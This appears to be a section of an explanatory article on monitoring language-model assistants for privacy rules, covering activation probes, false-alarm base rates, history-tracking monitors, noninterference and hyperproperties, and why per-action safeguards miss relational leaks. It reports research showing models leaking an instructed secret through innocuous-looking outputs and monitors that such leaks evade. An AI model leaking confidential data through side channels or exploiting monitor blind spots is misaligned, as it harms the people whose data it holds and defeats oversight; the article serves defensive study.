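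The monitor also needs very little extra compute because it reuses activations the model already computes. It added 0.063 milliseconds per turn, compared with 379 milliseconds for Llama Guard, a separate 12-billion-parameter model that screens requests. Llama Guard also flagged 76 per cent of the harmless single requests.

The near-perfect scores on single requests are weaker evidence than they appear. The insurance data combine 80 prompts with 200 patient records to make 16,000 cases. Das and Fioretto ensured that no combination appeared in both the training and test sets, but the same prompt could appear in both with different records. A probe that only recognised the 80 prompts would therefore score well. Tests against live attackers with other styles are more informative. With the threshold at zero, the monitor caught every attack in two new styles within five turns, though it also flagged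 one harmless conversation in one model.

The insurance scenario doesn't test a relational rule either. The person asking is always an insurance agent, so the verdict depends only on which information is requested. Das and Fioretto even built a privacy probe by combining probes for the individual sensitive topics, which reached 98 per cent accuracy at its best layer. To test the rule about doctors' own patients, they would need identical requests from different doctors.

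The directions were specific to each scenario. The insurance and scheduling-assistant directions were almost at right angles, and a general probe for harmful requests never exceeded 65 per cent accuracy on the insurance data. One direction may be enough for a given set of privacy norms, but a hospital with twenty sets might need twenty probes. It would also have to retrain them whenever it fine-tuned the model, since accuracy fell in most layers when Das and Fioretto applied probes trained on a base model to its instruction-tuned version.

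The monitor is designed to detect the intent behind a request, not an actual leak. It may therefore raise an alarm over a request that the model would have refused anyway. It would also miss a leak if a well-meaning visitor asked an innocent question and the model disclosed a diagnosis in reply. Reading the model's own privacy judgement may not solve this problem, because models leak private information even though probes can read such judgements from them.

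### Why most alarms can be false

Many tests of monitors use equal numbers of hostile and harmless cases, but violations are usually rare in practice. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a violation, and a probe catches 95 per cent of violations but wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless requests. The table shows the results for 100,000 requests.

| | Violations | Harmless requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
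| Alarm | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| No alarm | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5 per cent, are correct. In a test with equal numbers of violations and harmless requests, 98 per cent of the same probe's alarms would be correct. For half of the hospital's alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.095 per cent.

Demonstrating such a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. An engineer who sees no false alarms in 3,000 varied harmless requests can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. The NeuroFilter test set had about 40 insurance conversations. Even if all 40 had been harmless and none had set off an alarm, the true rate could have been as high as 7 per cent.

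A probe with many false alarms can still be useful if an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In the example, the probe clears 98 per cent of requests and leaves 2,093 for a slower monitor. If that monitor has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the probe's, it flags about 90 violations and 40 harmless requests, so 69 per cent of its alarms are correct. Two probes on the same activations would probably make many of the same mistakes, which is a reason to use a different kind of monitor for the second check.

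### Keeping a history

Enforcing the rule about rival sponsors requires a record of which files have been opened. An ordinary program outside the model can keep that record and block access to a rival's file, regardless of how the network represents the rule.

In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable on its own but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to share. Without a monitor, the model exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A monitor that compared each action with the purpose of the task made almost no difference (20 of 60 runs). A monitor that added up previous disclosures reduced the number to zero and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. Gemma 4 never exceeded the limit, even without a monitor.

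A more detailed history also records where information came from. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, label every agent, tool and database with security attributes and draw a graph of which has passed information to which. Fixed policies then allow an action, block it or ask the user, depending on the path that led to it. On their benchmarks, agents completed about as many tasks with this monitor as without protection. Another system, which relies on language models to plan and isolate tool use, wrongly blocked up to 20 per cent of harmless cases in tasks with several tools.

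### When one run is not enough

A transcript may not show whether an assistant keeps the last hospital rule, that replies to visitors must not depend on the diagnosis. Suppose a visitor asks how late she can stay with Ms Varga, who has a broken leg. One assistant answers "until eight" whatever the diagnosis. Another answers "until eight" unless the patient has an infection, in which case it says "please ask a nurse". Both produce the same transcript for Ms Varga, but the second breaks the rule because its answer would have changed if she had an infection.

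Noninterference, the formal version of this rule, goes back to Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. Let w be a sequence of commands from all users, and let ⟦w⟧ᵤ be what user u sees after it. Delete from w every command by members of a group G, and call the result P(w). The group G does not interfere with another group if, for every sequence w and every user u in that other group,

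⟦w⟧ᵤ = ⟦P(w)⟧ᵤ

If G is the staff who enter diagnoses and the other group is the visitors, deleting every diagnosis must leave the visitors' screens unchanged.

Clarkson and Schneider later coined the term "hyperproperty" for requirements of this kind. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call the record of one run a trace, and describe a system by the set T of all its possible traces. Access control is a property of single traces, because a violation consists of one operation by someone who lacked the right to perform it. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set T. One version of the secrecy requirement is

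for all t and t′ in T: if start(t) =ᴸ start(t′), then t ≈ᴸ t′

where the symbols =ᴸ and ≈ᴸ mean that a person without clearance can't tell the two starting states, or the two traces, apart. Two traces are enough to prove a violation, so the condition is called 2-safety. As Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, puts it, requirements about information flow call for an analysis of the relationship between multiple executions.

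Clarkson and Schneider illustrate the problem with a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, without specifying how it chooses. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the possible outputs reveal nothing about it. A second system always outputs the secret. The first system could also have produced any of these outputs, so inspecting single outputs cannot distinguish the two systems.

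For a language model, the probability of each output also matters. If the first system picks each of its three options a third of the time, its output equals the secret bit two thirds of the time. The secret therefore changes how probable each output is, even though it doesn't change which outputs are possible.

### Comparing runs of a model that samples

A language model usually picks its words at random from the probabilities it computes, so two runs can differ even when the prompt is identical. A single pair of different replies therefore proves nothing. The rule has to compare whole distributions:

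P(y | x, d) = P(y | x, d′)

for every reply y, every pair of diagnoses d and d′, and every x, which stands for the request and the rest of the record. A common measure of how far two distributions are apart is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |P(y | x, d) − P(y | x, d′)|, summed over all replies. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no reply in common.

*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) uses this distance to measure how changes to a prompt affect a model's answers. In one test, an instruction about length also changed the content of the answers. The model had usually named the album *The Dark Side of the Moon*, but when asked to answer in 20 words, it named that album every time, which moved the distribution by 0.1.

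An engineer would test the hospital assistant by running the same visitor's question many times with one diagnosis in the record and many times with another. Whole replies rarely recur word for word, so the engineer has to compare features, such as whether a reply gives the ward number. Suppose the assistant leaves it out of 10 per cent of replies when the patient has a broken leg and 30 per cent when she has an infection. The distance for this feature is then 0.2. If both diagnoses are equally likely beforehand, a visitor who sees only this feature of one reply can guess the diagnosis correctly at most (1 + 0.2) / 2, or 60 per cent, of the time.

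With 100 runs for each diagnosis, the engineer would expect 10 omissions for one and 30 for the other, a difference of more than three and a half standard errors. Ten runs each would give about one omission and three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the true rates were 10 and 12 per cent, the engineer would need about 4,400 runs each to expect a difference of three standard errors. The test can also miss a leak in a feature nobody thought to compare.

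In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) show that such dependence can be strong even when the text looks harmless. They put a four-digit PIN in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for ten random even numbers. There were five conditions, four with different PINs and one with none. Using the model's weights, they could identify the condition from a single list 77.2 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. Accuracy stayed above 73 per cent after they discarded lists containing the PIN or a near copy. A warning that someone would audit the output for leaks lowered accuracy to 44 per cent, still more than double chance.

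These leaks happen only when outputs can vary. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked for numbers from 1 to 10, the lists were nearly identical and accuracy fell to chance. Holtzman and West found no leakage in short jokes, because models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. A hospital could therefore reduce the risk by answering visitors' routine questions with fixed sentences, as long as the choice of sentence doesn't depend on the diagnosis.

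A monitor could also wait for suitable pairs of runs to occur in ordinary use, but it would need a large memory. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, explain that if all runs must have the same output, the monitor can store the first run and compare every later one with it. If only runs with equal inputs must have equal outputs, it has to store an output for every input it has seen. Visitors rarely ask the same question about two records that differ only in the diagnosis, so the hospital's monitor might wait a long time for a match. Creating the second run is more practical, for example by replacing the secret with a dummy value.

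### Approving actions one at a time

Many safeguards for AI agents approve or block each action separately. Pandey and colleagues prove that no such safeguard can enforce a rule like the one about visitors. They call such a rule "relational" because it relates two runs. The rule about own patients is not relational in this sense, since it relates two people and a single run can show whether it was kept.

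In one example, a scheduling assistant may share when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, the busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the busy slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. The same slots are free in both runs, and either offer would be acceptable by itself. If the assistant changed its offer because of the hidden reason, it has broken the rule.

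Their formula for the rule permits some differences between runs. If two runs have the same public inputs and agree on everything the purpose allows to affect the disclosure, they must also agree on the parts of the disclosure that count. Taken literally, the hospital's rule would forbid the assistant to tell visitors of an infectious patient to wear a mask. With this formula, the hospital could list "mask required" among the facts that may affect a reply and keep the rest of the diagnosis secret.

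A single run always agrees with itself, so a system with only that run would keep the rule. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never flags a compliant system therefore can't flag any run, and it misses every violation. Pandey and colleagues add that when agents sample, any single exchange could have come from a safe agent or a leaky one. Even comparing many runs then gives only statistical evidence.

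They also had nine language models judge the scheduling example step by step, 30 times each. Eight never blocked it. Kimi K2.6 blocked it 3 times, but also blocked a harmless version once. All nine blocked an openly forbidden action every time, so they were not approving everything. When the judges saw both runs together, eight flagged the violation all 30 times, and Llama 4 Maverick did so 17 times. The results don't include how often the judges flagged harmless pairs, and a judge that objected to every pair would also have flagged all 30 violations.

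Pandey and colleagues then tested whether a real agent breaks the rule. In 80 runs, the slots that Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered showed no sign of depending on the hidden reason. A first analysis had reported a leak, but the software had counted an incidental difference in wording between the conditions, and the offered slots were identical. Comparing runs can therefore also produce false alarms if it measures a difference that the rule doesn't cover.

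### Tracking labels instead

A monitor that can observe only one run can still enforce the visitors' rule if the hospital accepts false alarms. It can track labels, as in Denning's lattice model, and block any reply computed from medical information.

The number of false alarms depends on what counts as "computed from". Suppose 1,000 visitors ask questions while the full record is in the prompt, and the diagnosis affects 5 of the replies. A strict monitor labels all 1,000 replies as medical, so it stops the 5 leaks but also 995 harmless replies, such as those about parking.

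A looser monitor tracks only explicit copying, such as when an agent inserts a field from the record into a message. It blocks far less, but it misses the scheduling example, because the assistant copies nothing secret into its offer and the hidden reason affects only which slot the assistant chooses.

Pandey and colleagues rated six published safeguards from their designs, without running them. The two strongest, Fides and SAFEFLOW, track labels and cover seven of the study's eight kinds of violation, though they raise some false alarms on one of the seven. All six safeguards miss the eighth kind because none of them compares runs. According to Pandey and colleagues, Fides's developers acknowledge that it doesn't prevent leaks through an agent's choice of next action.

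Removing the diagnosis from the input avoids both the leaks and the false alarms. But it requires an extra run whenever the assistant also needs the full record for another purpose, and the assistant loses any help the diagnosis would have given.

### Diffuse storage and undecidable runs

Some rules are impossible to check from one run. This is independent of how hard they are to find inside a network, as the table shows for the name ban and the visitors' rule.

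| | One run settles the rule | Only several runs settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Few parts involved | One direction keeps a name out of replies | One attention head carries the diagnosis into replies |
| Many parts involved | Hundreds of parts keep a name out of replies | Many heads each let the diagnosis shift replies slightly |

Diffuse storage makes a rule harder to edit or read from activations. More training data, or a probe that covers several layers, may help. Diffuse storage doesn't affect checking whether the rule is kept with a string filter, a lookup or a history of opened files.

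Even a probe that read the diagnosis perfectly wouldn't solve the second difficulty, because the diagnosis is in the activations on every request that includes the record, whether or not it affects the reply. In the PIN experiment, a probe read the first digit correctly 97.8 per cent of the time at the first token of the output. An alarm based on that probe would go off for nearly every list, including lists the PIN had not influenced.

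Bhardwaj and colleagues also found signs that part of the leak is local to certain layers. Removing a direction associated with the PIN in the middle layers lowered identification accuracy by up to 50 percentage points, though the average effect across all the settings they tried was close to zero. An engineer who found such a direction could use it to reduce a leak. But showing that the direction carries the secret into the output would again take more than one run, because the engineer would have to change it and compare the results.
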